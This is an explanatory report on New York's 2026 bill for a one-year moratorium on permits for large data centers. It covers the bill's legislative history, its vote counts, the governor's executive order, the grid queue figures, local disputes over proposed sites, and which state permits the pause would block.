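# New York's data center moratorium bill of 2026

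## What is the bill, and how did it reach the governor?

On 4 June 2026, New York's Legislature passed a bill called the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which is numbered S10642 in the Senate and A11560 in the Assembly. For one year, the bill would stop the state's Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC) from issuing permits to new data centers with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. It would also set lasting rules on data centers' power and water, their construction labor, and what their owners pay to nearby communities.

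As of 5 December 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul has neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and the Legislature does not appear to have formally delivered it to her, which would start her time to decide. The latest account, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026), describes the bill as still on its way to her desk on 2 December. A narrower pause is already in force under Executive Order No. 62, which Hochul signed on 14 July and which holds up state permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. Signing the bill would extend the pause to smaller facilities and back it with permanent law.

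People on all sides call the one-year halt on issuing permits a moratorium. Data centers already in operation would keep running.

### Data centers and megawatts

A data center is a building, or a group of buildings, full of computers that people use remotely. Cuddy & Feder's *The State Legislature's Pause and Pressure on Data Center Development*, a law firm's commentary on the bill, lists the equipment inside (servers, storage systems, switches and routers) and some of the services that depend on it, including online payments, streaming video and AI. The Legislature was not targeting most data centers. In an announcement that the New York State Senate published on 2 June, the bill's Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, conceded that most do not strain the grid the way "hyperscale" ones do. "Hyperscale" has no fixed legal meaning. An Associated Press report, which ABC11 ran as *New York won't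 build big data centers for a year* (2026), used it for facilities that house thousands of servers and need massive amounts of energy and a steady supply of water for cooling.

AI is the main reason that data centers have grown so large. Training a large AI model means running many specialized processors on one job at the same time, and the processors exchange data so constantly that engineers want them close together, in one hall or on one campus. A current processor can draw a kilowatt or more, about as much as a microwave oven, so 20,000 of them could draw 20 megawatts, not counting cooling. Nearly all of that electricity becomes heat, which many cooling systems remove by evaporating water.

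In her statement after the vote, the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*, Gonzalez put data centers at 4% of the country's "energy demand" and on track to triple within three years. The 4% is plausible as a share of electricity but would be far too high as a share of all energy, which includes gasoline and heating fuel. The tripling is a forecast that depends heavily on how many of the announced projects companies build.

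A megawatt (MW) is one million watts, and it measures a rate of use, as miles per hour measure speed. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt. The bill sorts data centers by peak demand, the most power that a facility draws at any one time, and it calls anything with a peak of 20 MW or more a "large data center". (A few of its rules start lower, at 5 MW.)

Broadband Breakfast's *Pennsylvania Lawmakers Skip Over Data Center Moratorium Proposals and Tax Breaks* equated 10 MW with roughly 7,000 homes. At that rate, the bill's 20 MW threshold equals about 14,000 homes and the executive order's threshold about 35,000. These are rough figures from another state. A facility that drew 20 MW around the clock would use 175,200 megawatt-hours a year, or about 12,500 kilowatt-hours for each of 14,000 homes. Many New York households, especially those in apartments, use much less, so the equivalent number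 of New York homes is probably higher. On the other hand, a data center does not run at its peak all year. The smallest facility the moratorium would cover can probably draw as much power as the homes of a small city.

### The agencies involved

The moratorium would work entirely through the Department of Environmental Conservation (DEC), which issues the state's environmental permits, such as those for air emissions and water discharges. Under the text the New York State Senate published, DEC could not issue a "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval" to a large data center until a year after the bill took effect. DEC would also have to write a statewide report on data centers' environmental effects.

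The Public Service Commission (PSC) regulates the companies that sell electricity, gas and water. Under existing state law, a utility may charge a rate only if it has filed the rate with the PSC and the PSC has approved it. Employees of the Department of Public Service (DPS), the PSC's staff agency, examine the filings and advise the commissioners who vote on them. The PSC would be responsible for much of what remains in effect after the bill's one-year pause, because the bill requires utilities to put large data centers in a separate customer group with its own charges.

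The New York Independent System Operator (NYISO) is a federally regulated nonprofit company, not a state agency. It runs the high-voltage grid, balances supply and demand from minute to minute, and operates the wholesale market where utilities buy power. The bill refers to it as the "federally designated bulk system operator" and calls for DEC and the PSC to consult or coordinate with it. Developers who want to connect a very large new load to the grid have to deal with both NYISO and their local utility, so NYISO's list of pending requests is the usual source for estimates of how much new demand may be coming.

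Residents complain most often about electricity bills, but DEC does not set electricity rates. Halting DEC permits can delay new demand without changing who pays for it. That is a reason for the bill's second half, which has a separate history.

### From a three-year halt to a one-year bill

Before June 2026, some New York lawmakers who worried about data centers wanted to temporarily stop new ones, while others had been introducing separate bills to regulate them.

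Senator Liz Krueger and Assemblymember Anna Kelles put forward the main proposal to stop new data centers in February 2026. Their bill, S9144 in the Senate and A10141 in the Assembly, would have barred every level of government, including towns and counties, from issuing permits for new data centers for three years. It also addressed the effect of data centers on utility rates. The bill did not get far. FastDemocracy's *Imposes a moratorium on data center permit issuance*, which tracks the Assembly version, shows that it was introduced on 9 February and referred to the Environmental Conservation Committee the same day, and records no action after that.

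The piecemeal bills were older, and some fared better. An Assembly bill from September 2025, summarized in Bill Sponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 9086*, would have made data centers disclose their energy use every year, required the PSC to design a surcharge and discount plan for them, and banned incentives for fossil-fuel power in their utility contracts. Another, described in Bill Sponsor's *New York Assembly Bill 9297*, would have required hyperscale data centers to offset their electricity demand by paying to electrify households. The Assembly passed it on 18 May 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee, had her own bills on disclosure, rates and water.

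In the last week of the session, legislative leaders merged the two lines of bills. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie described the result as more of an omnibus bill, "a combination of a number of bills". He presented the one-year moratorium as a compromise with advocates who had sought three years, according to WAMC's *New York to adopt nation-first moratorium on data centers* (2026). *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers* (Casper, 2026) traced the bill's provisions to at least four of Gonzalez's earlier bills. Gonzalez sponsored the merged bill in the Senate, and Didi Barrett, who chairs the Energy Committee, sponsored it in the Assembly. The New York State Assembly's *A11560 Summary* lists the sponsor as "Rules (Barrett)" because the Assembly's Rules Committee formally introduces bills late in a session on behalf of the members who want them.

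Advocates gave up more than two years of the halt they had sought. Because the omnibus bill requires only DEC to stop, developers can also use the pause to collect approvals from willing town boards, which the Krueger and Kelles bill would have prevented. The usual argument for a moratorium is that the state should study first and permit afterward. The omnibus bill halts permits for twelve months but gives DEC eighteen to finish its statewide report, so DEC could lawfully resume issuing permits up to six months before the report is due. A three-year halt would have left time for the report and for some lawmaking in response.

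The omnibus bill also dropped some of the earlier bill's rules. It places no general duty on operators to disclose their energy use each year. Instead, DEC would gather the figures once, for its report. The ban on fossil-fuel incentives is gone. A separate customer group replaces the surcharge, and this may well be stronger, since the utility would have to recover the whole cost of serving that group from its members. The bill keeps household electrification, in the form of heat pumps, solar panels and batteries for residents of the host community (the city, town or village where a developer proposes a large data center). The earlier bill based the owner's duty on the electricity demand it had to offset, but the omnibus bill lets the PSC set the amount after weighing expected demand, the community's wishes and other factors.

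In return, both groups got a bill that could pass. Kelles and Krueger, who wrote the three-year version, evidently thought the trade worth making. The Assembly's summary lists Kelles as the first co-sponsor, and LegiScan's *NY S10642* (2026) lists Krueger among the Senate co-sponsors. The combination also somewhat protected the bill from the criticism that it was only a delay, because most of its sections are unrelated to the pause and would stay in force after it ended.

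### The votes of 4 June

The bill's passage took four days. Gonzalez and Barrett's bill appeared on Monday 1 June, and by the next day leaders planned to pass it (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers plan to OK one-year data center moratorium*). New York's constitution requires a bill to be on members' desks in its final form for at least three legislative days before the final vote, unless the governor certifies that the vote cannot wait. Monday was barely early enough for a Thursday vote, and lawmakers meant to leave Albany that week. This left little time for hearings on the combined text or for amendments, although several of its parts had been before the Legislature for months.

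According to the timeline in PolicyRisk's *Enacts the responsible data center development act*, the Assembly's Ways and Means Committee received the bill on Monday and reported it on Wednesday to the Rules Committee, which cleared it for the floor the same day. The Assembly passed it on Thursday 4 June. The Senate then replaced its own bill, S10642, with the identical A11560, which it passed and returned to the Assembly. This is why news reports give both numbers. The Assembly's text will go to the governor.

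Barrett opened the Assembly debate by describing residents' worry and confusion about data centers, and called the bill a chance for state leaders "to say we want a pause". Senator Rachel May of Syracuse argued that large projects raise questions beyond what local boards can normally handle. Republicans answered that other states were recruiting the same companies, and that the Legislature was taking decisions away from local governments. Newsday, which reported these exchanges, also described a late attempt to block the bill by building and construction unions, which are often allies of the Democrats. The unions argued that a moratorium would lead to job losses and send developers elsewhere even after it ended. They opposed the bill despite its section for their members, which sets requirements on prevailing wages and apprenticeships.

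The Assembly passed the bill 102 to 39. Published counts for the Senate differ by one vote. Newsday and Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* gave 44 to 16, while TechInformed's *New York may temporarily freeze new large data centers* gave 43 to 17. PolicyRisk's page has a roll call that also shows 43 to 17. The page labels it a House vote, but the total of 60 fits the Senate, which has 63 seats, and not the Assembly, where 141 members voted. A roll call is better evidence than a tally in a news story written that night, so 43 to 17 is more likely correct. On either count, the bill narrowly exceeded the two-thirds of each house's members needed to override a veto, which is 42 in the Senate and 100 in the Assembly.

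Newsday described the voting as largely along party lines, while the New York Public Interest Research Group (NYPIRG), which supported the bill, described its support as bipartisan. Both descriptions are fair. Democrats won 41 of the Senate's 63 seats in the 2024 election, and the bill received 43 votes there, so at least two Republicans probably voted for it, and more if any Democrat was absent or opposed. In the Assembly, one Republican, Anil Beephan Jr., co-sponsored the bill alongside about three dozen Democrats. Still, Democrats sponsored the bill and cast nearly all the votes for it, and the floor speeches against it came from Republicans.

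### From June to December

Hochul, who was running for reelection in November, had avoided committing herself. The day before the vote, she told reporters at an event in Brooklyn that she would look at the one-year moratorium knowing "that the status quo can't continue". Bloomberg Government's *New York Lawmakers on Track to Halt Data Center Construction* noted that she had not backed a moratorium outright and had consistently said that data centers should cover their own energy costs without raising local customers' bills.

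After a bill passes both houses in New York, the Legislature holds it before delivering it to the governor. Deliveries run through the summer and autumn, usually at a pace agreed between the governor's office and legislative leaders. Hughes (2026), in *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*, counted more than 750 bills from the 2026 session and put this one at the top of those still waiting in early September. The bill takes effect on becoming law, and its year of halted permits runs from that date, so six months of delay have postponed the moratorium without shortening it. The delay has also given developers six more months to begin construction, which would exempt a project from the halt.

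Hochul issued her own order in July, during this wait, which changed what the sponsors had to argue. In June they could argue that New York would have no pause without the bill. By late August Gonzalez was instead arguing that the order covers only the larger facilities, while the bill would cover those of 20 MW and up (*Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill*, 2026). She was still pressing for the broader rules on 10 November, a week after the election, when *Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer* (2026) tied her campaign to a public meeting in Rochester about projects proposed for that region. She also spoke at a rally for the bill on 2 December.

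## Which data centers are proposed in New York, and why do residents object?

As of September 2026, developers had asked to connect more than 14,000 MW of large new loads to New York's grid, equal to about 45% of the state's peak demand in 2025. They will probably build only a small part of this. But a single data center campus can use more power than all the homes in its county, and the loudest objections come from people who live near a few proposed sites.

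### How much do developers want to build?

These totals come from NYISO's interconnection queue, its list of pending requests. NYISO counted six large loads in the queue in 2022 and 29 in July 2025. JD Supra's *NYISO Considers Revisions to Large Load Interconnection Process* gave 48 for the end of 2025, and NYISO's annual report, *Power Trends 2026*, gave 51 for 1 May 2026. The latest count is 53, from *Upstate growth and winter fuel risks add urgency* (2026) on the local news site FingerLakes1.com. The last column below compares each total with the 2025 peak of 31,405 MW.

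| Date | Large loads in the queue | Combined demand (MW) | Share of 2025 state peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 1,045 | 3% |
| July 2025 | 29 | 6,055 | 19% |
| 31 December 2025 | 48 | about 12,000 | 38% |
| 1 May 2026 | 51 | 12,670 | 40% |
| September 2026 | 53 | over 14,000 | 45% |

The total roughly doubled in the second half of 2025. It covers every kind of large load in the queue, including semiconductor factories, other manufacturers and hydrogen producers as well as data centers.

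The law firm Linklaters put data center requests alone at nearly 12 GW as of May 2026, including more than 8 GW from 2025. But the *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026) from NYISO's Market Monitoring Unit, which reviews how well NYISO's markets work, gives the same 8 GW figure for 2025 requests from large loads of all kinds. Linklaters was probably counting all or nearly all of the queue as data centers.

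Supporters of the earlier three-year bill cited lower projections, in which data centers could add more than 9,000 MW of demand in New York, according to Hoodline's *Albany Revolt Targets Data Center Boom With Three-Year Freeze* (2026). The queue already stood at around 12,000 MW by then, so their figure may cover only data centers or come from an older version of the queue. They also said 9,000 MW was roughly double the electricity that households use now, which looks too high. Constant demand of 9,000 MW would come to about 79 million megawatt-hours a year, and New York's homes use roughly 50 million.

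*Data Center Moratorium On Gov. Hochul's Desk*, an article in the real estate outlet Bisnow, described the 12,670 MW in the May queue as more than twice New York City's consumption. That is about right for the city's average use, but on a hot summer afternoon the city draws nearly the full 12,670 MW.

The queue also omits some projects that the bill would cover. As the NYISO MMU explained, a load that connects directly to the high-voltage grid must go through NYISO's process if it exceeds 10 MW, but a load on local lines must do so only if it exceeds 80 MW. The queue would therefore omit a 60 MW data center on a local utility's lines, even though the bill's moratorium begins at 20 MW.

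### Why is the queue not a forecast?

A developer joins the queue by asking to connect a certain amount of demand at a certain place. NYISO then carries out a system impact study, which tests whether the new load would make the high-voltage grid less reliable. Once a NYISO committee approves the study, the developer and the utility that owns the lines negotiate an agreement and work out the upgrades and who pays for them. NYISO is not a party to that agreement and does not approve or reject the data center itself. Its study of one project also does not test whether New York would have enough power plants if many of the other projects in the queue were built.

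Most requests are at an early stage. Of the 51 projects in the May queue, 33 had not finished the system impact study, 14 had an approved one, three had reached the more detailed facilities study that follows, and one was under construction.

A developer that wants one data center may apply at several sites because it cannot know in advance which town will welcome it or which utility can serve it soonest. A place in the queue also costs very little compared with a campus worth billions of dollars. Energy Central's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* described many of the requests in Texas as "phantom" loads of this kind. New York developers have the same incentive, although it is unclear how many of the state's 53 requests are duplicates. Other requests will fail because the developer cannot get financing, permits or a tenant.

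The record so far supports this. Large loads totaling only about 500 MW have started operating in New York in the past decade, by the NYISO MMU's estimate, and most of those were cryptocurrency mines. Power plants and other supply projects, which have their own process, show the same gap between paperwork and construction. Since 2019, 106 of them, with 14,285 MW of capacity, have completed NYISO's process, but only 14 are under construction. (Bisnow reported that NYISO had connected all 106 to the grid, which misreads the figure.)

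NYISO's forecasters expect far less new demand than the queue total. In July 2025, they thought large loads might add 2,500 to 4,000 MW by 2035. The queue had more than doubled by May 2026, yet *Power Trends 2026* forecast no more than about 2,880 MW by 2040. A draft NYISO assessment from this fall assumes about 2,700 MW by 2036, according to a summary in *Upstate growth and winter fuel risks add urgency*. Computing facilities make up about 1,700 MW of that, equal to 5% of the 2025 peak.

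This forecast is a much better guide than the 14,000 MW in the queue, but it could still be too low. Four upstate proposals, in the towns of Alabama, Massena, Lansing and Lysander, would together draw about 1,735 MW at full size, enough to use up the whole ten-year forecast for computing. NYISO's market monitoring unit stressed that NYISO has no way to predict how many projects developers will build, and that some can be built faster than the power plants needed to serve them. Even with only 2,700 MW of large loads, the draft assessment finds that the state would run short of dependable supply from 2033, partly because its power plants are aging.

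### Alabama, Genesee County

Stream Data Centers wants to build a three-building campus in the rural town of Alabama, which has fewer than 2,000 people and lies between Buffalo and Rochester. The campus would be in the Science, Technology and Advanced Manufacturing Park (STAMP), a large industrial site run by the county's economic development agency. Hoodline reported its size as 2.2 million square feet and the developers' cost estimate as $19.4 billion. Bisnow put its power demand at 500 MW. At roughly 700 homes per megawatt, that would equal the demand of 350,000 homes, in a county with fewer than 60,000 residents.

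Stream plans to use hydropower from Niagara Falls, recycle water, and treat its wastewater. It has filed site plans and asked for tax breaks. It also needs the land, part of which belongs to Plug Power, a hydrogen company. The day after Hochul signed her order, Ashley (2026) reported in *Plug Power announces land sale to Stream Data Centers* that Plug's chief executive still expected the $142 million sale to go through, with a final deadline in March. The deadline is about four months before the governor's pause is due to end, so Stream may have to pay for the site without knowing whether the state will let it build there.

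Neighbors worry about water, strain on the grid, and noise at all hours. Some also object to the subsidies. Cheryl Cordes, who lives in the town, told reporters at a Capitol rally in May that officials should "stop giving tax incentives to billionaires to pollute our communities".

The Tonawanda Seneca Nation, whose reservation borders the industrial park, bases its objection on the 1794 Treaty of Canandaigua, in which the United States promised the Haudenosaunee Confederacy the "free use and enjoyment" of its lands. On the treaty's anniversary, 11 November, Global Justice Ecology Project's *Stop the STAMP Data Center on Seneca Land* (2026) carried an appeal from the group Allies of TSN, which asked supporters to write to Hochul and demand that she stop the project permanently.

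The allies regard the land around the reservation as part of the Nation's homelands and want the state to rethink what the whole site is for. A one-year pause, better cooling, or a larger payment to the town would not satisfy that demand. The bill's community benefits would not obviously help the Nation either, because they go to residents of the host community, which here would be the town of Alabama.

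### Lansing, on Cayuga Lake

TeraWulf, a bitcoin mining company that has moved into AI data centers, wants to redevelop a former coal plant in Lansing, a town north of Ithaca. Reports of the project's size vary. Bisnow described a 138 MW campus that could grow to 400 MW, while *Pressure builds on Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026) gave 150 MW in September. The current plan is for up to about 300 MW, subject to engineering and utility studies. The smaller figures may refer to a first phase.

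In November, TeraWulf changed its proposal from four buildings in two phases to a single building of about 332,000 square feet. The company says this would cut the building area by 42% and require less digging. The cooling system would circulate fluid through an air-cooled closed loop. TeraWulf says that after an initial fill, the system would not draw water from Cayuga Lake for routine cooling or discharge cooling water into it.

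This responds to the objection residents have raised most often, but it has not settled the matter. *Lansing residents press TeraWulf on Cayuga Lake data center* (2026) reports that people at the company's open house on 1 December kept asking how the project would affect the lake. Cooling with air also generally takes more electricity than evaporating water, and the large fans are noisy. TeraWulf proposes to put the cooling equipment at ground level to limit the noise.

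Opponents have organized as the coalition FLX Strong (FLX is short for the Finger Lakes region), and their complaints go beyond water. In the campaign press release *Hundreds of FLX Residents Turn Out for Data Center Ban In Lansing* (readMedia, 2026), Harold Mills accused data center companies of "corrupting our politics" and "despoiling our homes with noise, light, air, and water pollution". Lisa Martin spoke of mass surveillance and of a future in which "capital does not control every aspect of our lives". Renee Vogelsang expected higher energy bills and did not want to sacrifice the region "for big tech billionaires".

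The Town Board considered regulating data centers before it turned toward a ban. At a packed meeting on 29 September, most members signaled that they were losing interest in regulation (*Lansing moves toward data center ban as TeraWulf debate reaches turning point*, 2026). They had begun to think that the industry might not belong in the town. On 17 November, hundreds of people came to a public hearing on a zoning change to prohibit data centers and cryptocurrency mines. By the campaign's account, most of them supported it, but others argued for the economic benefits. *Lansing could ban data centers tonight after packed public hearing* (2026) described both sets of arguments. The town's Planning Board took no side.

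The board voted for the ban the next evening, 3 to 2. Deputy Supervisor Joseph Wetmore agreed that the project could bring investment, jobs and tax revenue. But he doubted that the town could enforce operating conditions year after year, and did not want Lansing "to become the test case for these new technologies". Laurie Hemmings mentioned property values and the uncertain future of the AI industry, and wanted to wait for state rules. Supervisor Ruth Groff believed that most residents were opposed. Judy Drake and Christine Montague voted no, preferring a temporary pause while the town worked on regulations.

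The ban may not take effect. Under New York's Town Law, a written protest from the owners of at least 20% of the land in a proposed zoning change raises the requirement from a simple majority to three-fourths of the board, which in Lansing means four votes. A TeraWulf representative submitted such a protest at the hearing and said its signers owned more than 20% of the affected land. Groff called the result "a conditional vote, basically", and town officials were still checking the petition when *Lansing votes 3–2 for data center ban* (2026) appeared on 20 November.

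Opponents find the rule offensive because it counts acres rather than people. "Land does not vote, people do," Ben Basem of FLX Strong said in another press release, readMedia's *VICTORY* (2026). Defenders of such rules usually argue that owners bear the direct cost when a town restricts the use of their land, so a bare majority shouldn't be able to impose it too easily. If the protest qualifies, a temporary local halt looks like the most likely fallback, since Drake and Montague already favor one.

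TeraWulf's Lake Hawkeye subsidiary has also filed a court petition alleging that the town mishandled requests for public records and broke the state's Open Meetings Law (*TeraWulf takes Lansing to court over records requests* (2026)). Mills told a television station at the open house that the lawsuit conflicted with the company's friendly outreach. TeraWulf aims to submit updated plans and technical studies in February. It still needs an environmental review and other approvals before it can build, but it maintains that Hochul's order will not stop the project.

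### Towns that are more divided, or more willing

In Massena, near the Canadian border, another town board split 3 to 2, this time in favor of a data center. New York Almanack's *Officials Clear Path for Controversial Massena Data Center* (2026) reported in September that the vote cleared the way for a 635 MW, 1.5-million-square-foot facility near the St. Lawrence River. It would use more than twice as much power as the Lansing proposal. Massena has had heavy users of electricity for more than a century because aluminum makers came there for its hydropower. That history may make a data center seem less alien there than in the Finger Lakes.

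The board in Lysander, near Syracuse, adopted a six-month moratorium in early May after a crowded hearing and petition drives against a proposed 300 MW campus. The Legislature passed the bill a month later.

The developers' case is perhaps clearest in Niagara Falls, which has lost much of its industry and population. Niagara Falls Redevelopment, a private company, wants to build a $1.5 billion, nine-building campus on 53 acres it owns across from the Seneca Niagara Casino. The newspaper group CNHI reported in the spring that the city's planning board was still reviewing the plans. Parlato (2026), in *Niagara Falls Project Answers the Concerns Behind New York's Data Center Moratorium*, argued that the campus would provide 550 permanent jobs and $414 million in tax revenue. According to the article, it would also draw on a hydroelectric plant four miles away and pay for its own substation,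 so the public would spend nothing on the grid. The article is advocacy, and its figures are promises about an unbuilt project. The investment also works out to about $2.7 million per permanent job, which is a lot. Still, a city with few other offers might reasonably want the jobs and taxes.

In the Town of Tonawanda, the dispute is partly about existing pollution. A developer has proposed the Riverview Innovation Tech Campus on the former site of Tonawanda Coke. The company closed in 2018, five years after a federal jury convicted it of breaking air pollution and hazardous waste laws. The Clean Air Coalition of Western New York wants the town to require a "clear separation" between the end of the cleanup and the start of construction. Ben Stilson, a member, said the group would not let new industries "perpetuate the same injustices of the past".

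### Orangetown, Rockland County

A smaller proposal has also drawn opposition in Orangetown, a suburb north of New York City. DataBank already runs a data center there, in the hamlet of Orangeburg, and wants to add a second phase of 15 MW and about 78,000 square feet. The expansion would have 3% of the power of the STAMP campus.

After months of public outcry, the town's Planning Board voted unanimously in July to require a deeper environmental review. RCBJ's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers* described the vote as a "positive declaration" under the State Environmental Quality Review Act (SEQRA), which requires state and local agencies to consider environmental effects before they approve a project. A board issues a positive declaration when it finds that a project may do significant environmental harm, and the developer must then prepare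 a full environmental impact statement. The vote, which required no new state law, doesn't block the expansion, but the review will take time and money.

In June the town had also agreed to hire a consultant to study a moratorium of its own, which would not apply to DataBank's proposal. Hochul's order does not apply to it either, since both phases together stay under 50 MW, according to DataBank's attorney, Lino Sciarretta. The second phase is also below the bill's 20 MW threshold, but the two phases combined might not be.

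## What would the one-year moratorium stop?

For one year after the governor signed it, the bill would bar DEC from issuing a new environmental approval to any data center with a peak demand of 20 MW or more, unless the developer had already begun construction. Town boards could still approve projects, and DEC could still review applications. But almost every large data center needs at least one DEC approval before it can open, so the ban would delay most projects that are not yet under construction.

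Section 2 of the New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026) would put these rules in a new Article 31 of the state's Environmental Conservation Law. The article would also make public hearings a permanent requirement and instruct DEC to write a statewide report on data centers.

### Which data centers does it cover?

The bill defines a data center as a facility with a peak demand of at least 1 MW for computing, data processing, web hosting, streaming support, or related services that the PSC can add later. The definition leaves out manufacturing, so a semiconductor factory would not count. It does not mention cryptocurrency, but a bitcoin mine would probably count as "computing infrastructure".

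The facility must also receive electricity, gas or water from a utility or municipality, have requested it, or have caused the utility to spend money on serving it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval* warns that this requirement could cover projects at an early stage. A moratorium on new data centers would do very little if it covered only projects that already had electricity.

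The ban, the hearings, the separate utility charges and the payments to host communities apply only to data centers of 20 MW or more. The bill's energy efficiency goals apply from 1 MW, and its rules on renewable energy and construction labor apply from 5 MW.

A developer could not get under 20 MW by dividing a campus among several subsidiaries. The bill adds together all facilities at the same site that have the same owner, or that one company controls through shares, a contract or other means. DataBank's expansion in Orangetown is a close case because its 15 MW second phase would make the site a large data center if the first phase peaks at 5 MW or more. Two unrelated companies could still build 19 MW each on neighboring lots, and the bill does not define "site".

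Kelles, in *Data Center Moratorium Executive Order Response*, defended a 20 MW threshold over the governor's 50 MW because facilities below 50 MW can still have significant economic and environmental effects. Cuddy & Feder objected that 20 MW covers mid-sized data centers that serve all kinds of industries, whereas the hyperscale AI facilities in the news are typically 100 MW or more. Both points are right, but the choice probably makes little difference to the total demand the ban would hold back. In a statement published by the New York State Senate, Gonzalez counted 28 large data centers in NYISO's queue with a combined demand of 9,682 MW, an average of about 346 MW each. The lower threshold mainly affects smaller projects, some of which are not in the queue.

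A data center is exempt from all of these rules if a public research institution owns most of it, operates it or otherwise controls it, and uses it for research. A state university's supercomputer would qualify, but a private university's might not, because the bill does not define "public research institution."

### How do the ban and its exemptions work?

During the year, DEC could accept applications, ask for more information and draft permits, because the bill forbids only issuing them. A developer could have a finished application waiting when the moratorium ended. State law normally gives DEC 90 days or less to decide a complete application that needs no hearing, and the bill does not specify whether the moratorium would pause that deadline.

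DEC could still modify, renew, reissue or recertify any approval it had already issued. This protects operating data centers, whose permits expire and need renewal. It may also help a developer that takes over an old industrial site, since the exemption is not limited to permits issued for data centers. If the former coal plant in Lansing still has permits in force, TeraWulf could argue that it only needs to modify them. DEC might well answer that a data center is a new project and needs new permits.

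Large data centers that begin construction on or before the day the bill takes effect are also exempt. The bill does not define beginning construction. Pouring foundations surely counts, but clearing trees or signing a contract with a builder is more doubtful, and a developer with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake would have good reason to go to court over the definition. Still, few developers could rush to qualify, because they cannot lawfully start clearing a large site without coverage under DEC's stormwater rules, and they usually need the town's approval as well.

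The bill's ban does not mention expansions, though its sponsors may have meant to cover them, as they did in the section on payments to host communities. An existing large data center seeking a permit for another building could argue that it is exempt because it began construction years ago. The governor's order applies to both construction and expansion, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026).

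### Which approvals does a data center need from DEC?

A data center developer needs a set of DEC approvals rather than a single permit, and the set depends on the site, the cooling system and the source of backup power. Davis Wright Tremaine listed wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits as likely. Pennsylvania's environmental regulator, DEP, lists similar permits as its most common for data centers, along with permits for generator fuel tanks.

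**Air.** Most large data centers keep diesel generators in case the grid fails, and Nixon Peabody's *Water, air, and backup power* (2026) lists air permits for backup power among the main permitting risks for AI facilities. The New York State Department of Environmental Conservation's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* exempts emergency generators from permits at sites that are not major sources of pollution, but not generators that the owner also runs to reduce its demand on the grid at busy times.

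However, a companion rule, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. Tit. 6 §§ 201-3.1*, requires the owner to count the exempt generators' potential emissions when determining whether the whole site is a major source. Upstate, the threshold is usually 100 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. An old draft rule on NYISO's website limited emergency generators to 500 hours a year. In that time, a 3 MW diesel generator that just met the federal limit for large emergency engines (6.4 grams per kilowatt-hour) would emit about 10 tons, mostly nitrogen oxides. Ten such generators, which could back up 30 MW, would reach the threshold. A 20 MW data center might therefore avoid an air permit, but a 100 MW campus with diesel backup would almost certainly need a major-source permit or another DEC approval that capped its emissions.

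**Water and wetlands.** A developer needs a permit to build a system that can take 100,000 gallons or more a day from a lake, river or aquifer, and another to discharge wastewater into one. Many data centers need neither, because they buy water from the town and use its sewers. A developer also needs a permit to build in or beside a state-protected wetland, but can avoid that requirement by building elsewhere on the site.

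**Stormwater permits and fuel tank registrations** are harder to avoid. Anyone who disturbs an acre or more of land needs coverage under DEC's general permit for construction stormwater. DEC writes a general permit once for a whole class of activity, and each builder then files a notice and a plan for controlling runoff. Owners must also register diesel tanks with DEC if they hold more than 1,100 gallons in total, only a few hours' fuel for one large generator.

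Stream's campus in the town of Alabama shows how these rules combine. The town's draft *Supplemental Findings Statement* (May 2026) found no wetlands where Stream would build and no long-term withdrawal or discharge of groundwater, so Stream would not need a wetland permit. But the company planned to bring in about 392,000 cubic yards of fill, and earthmoving on that scale requires coverage under the stormwater permit. The draft also described the project as having no combustion processes, which would be very unusual for a 500 MW campus, and listed its final finding on air quality as "TBD".

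A project that needed no approval from DEC could go ahead during the moratorium. It would have to be something like a refitted warehouse on town water and sewers, with little earthmoving and no large diesel tanks. Few data centers of 20 MW or more fit that description.

The bill is stricter here than the governor's order, which pauses only discretionary approvals. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* and an alert from Davis Polk both read the order as leaving registrations and general permits available. The bill expressly covers registrations and any "other form of approval". Lawyers could still dispute whether a builder covered by a general permit has received an approval that DEC "issued", but the broader reading, under which the bill covers general permits, looks more natural.

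### What could go ahead during the year?

Greenberg Traurig said the moratorium is "not a blanket freeze". Planning boards could still approve site plans, county agencies could grant tax breaks, and NYISO and the utilities could study new connections. Federal agencies could issue their own permits.

Towns could also impose longer moratoriums than the state's. The New Pine Plains Herald reported that East Fishkill, in Dutchess County, approved a three-year moratorium on large-scale data centers after a potential 1,000 MW project drew opposition.

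The Republican complaint about local control, reported in Newsday's *Legislature moves ahead on plan to slow data centers* (2026), was partly right. A town that wanted a data center could not get it built until DEC was free to issue the permits. However, the bill overrides no zoning decision, and towns keep all of their powers to refuse data centers.

### The permanent hearing rule

After the moratorium ended, a developer would still have to hold a public hearing before DEC could issue any approval for a large data center. The hearing must be in person, in a community where the developer plans to build, and at least three months before the approval. Residents must have at least 30 days' notice. Getting from notice to permit would therefore take at least about four months, although DEC could review the application during that time.

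The notice may be more useful than the hearing. It must give the exact location and explain in detail the expected energy and water use, the effects on the energy system and wastewater, and the state and local incentives the developer has received or applied for. In the town of Alabama, the notice would have had to disclose Stream's request for $801 million in tax incentives. Ciurczak (2026) reported that figure for the Sierra Club's Niagara group in *Update on STAMP Data Center*.

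The developer must explain at the hearing how it would reduce any harm to the community, and must pay all the costs, including those of DEC and DPS. Residents cannot veto the project, and the bill does not require DEC to respond to their comments. One hearing is enough even if the site crosses a town line. The notice goes to residents of the host community, so the neighboring Tonawanda Seneca Nation might not receive one for Stream's campus.

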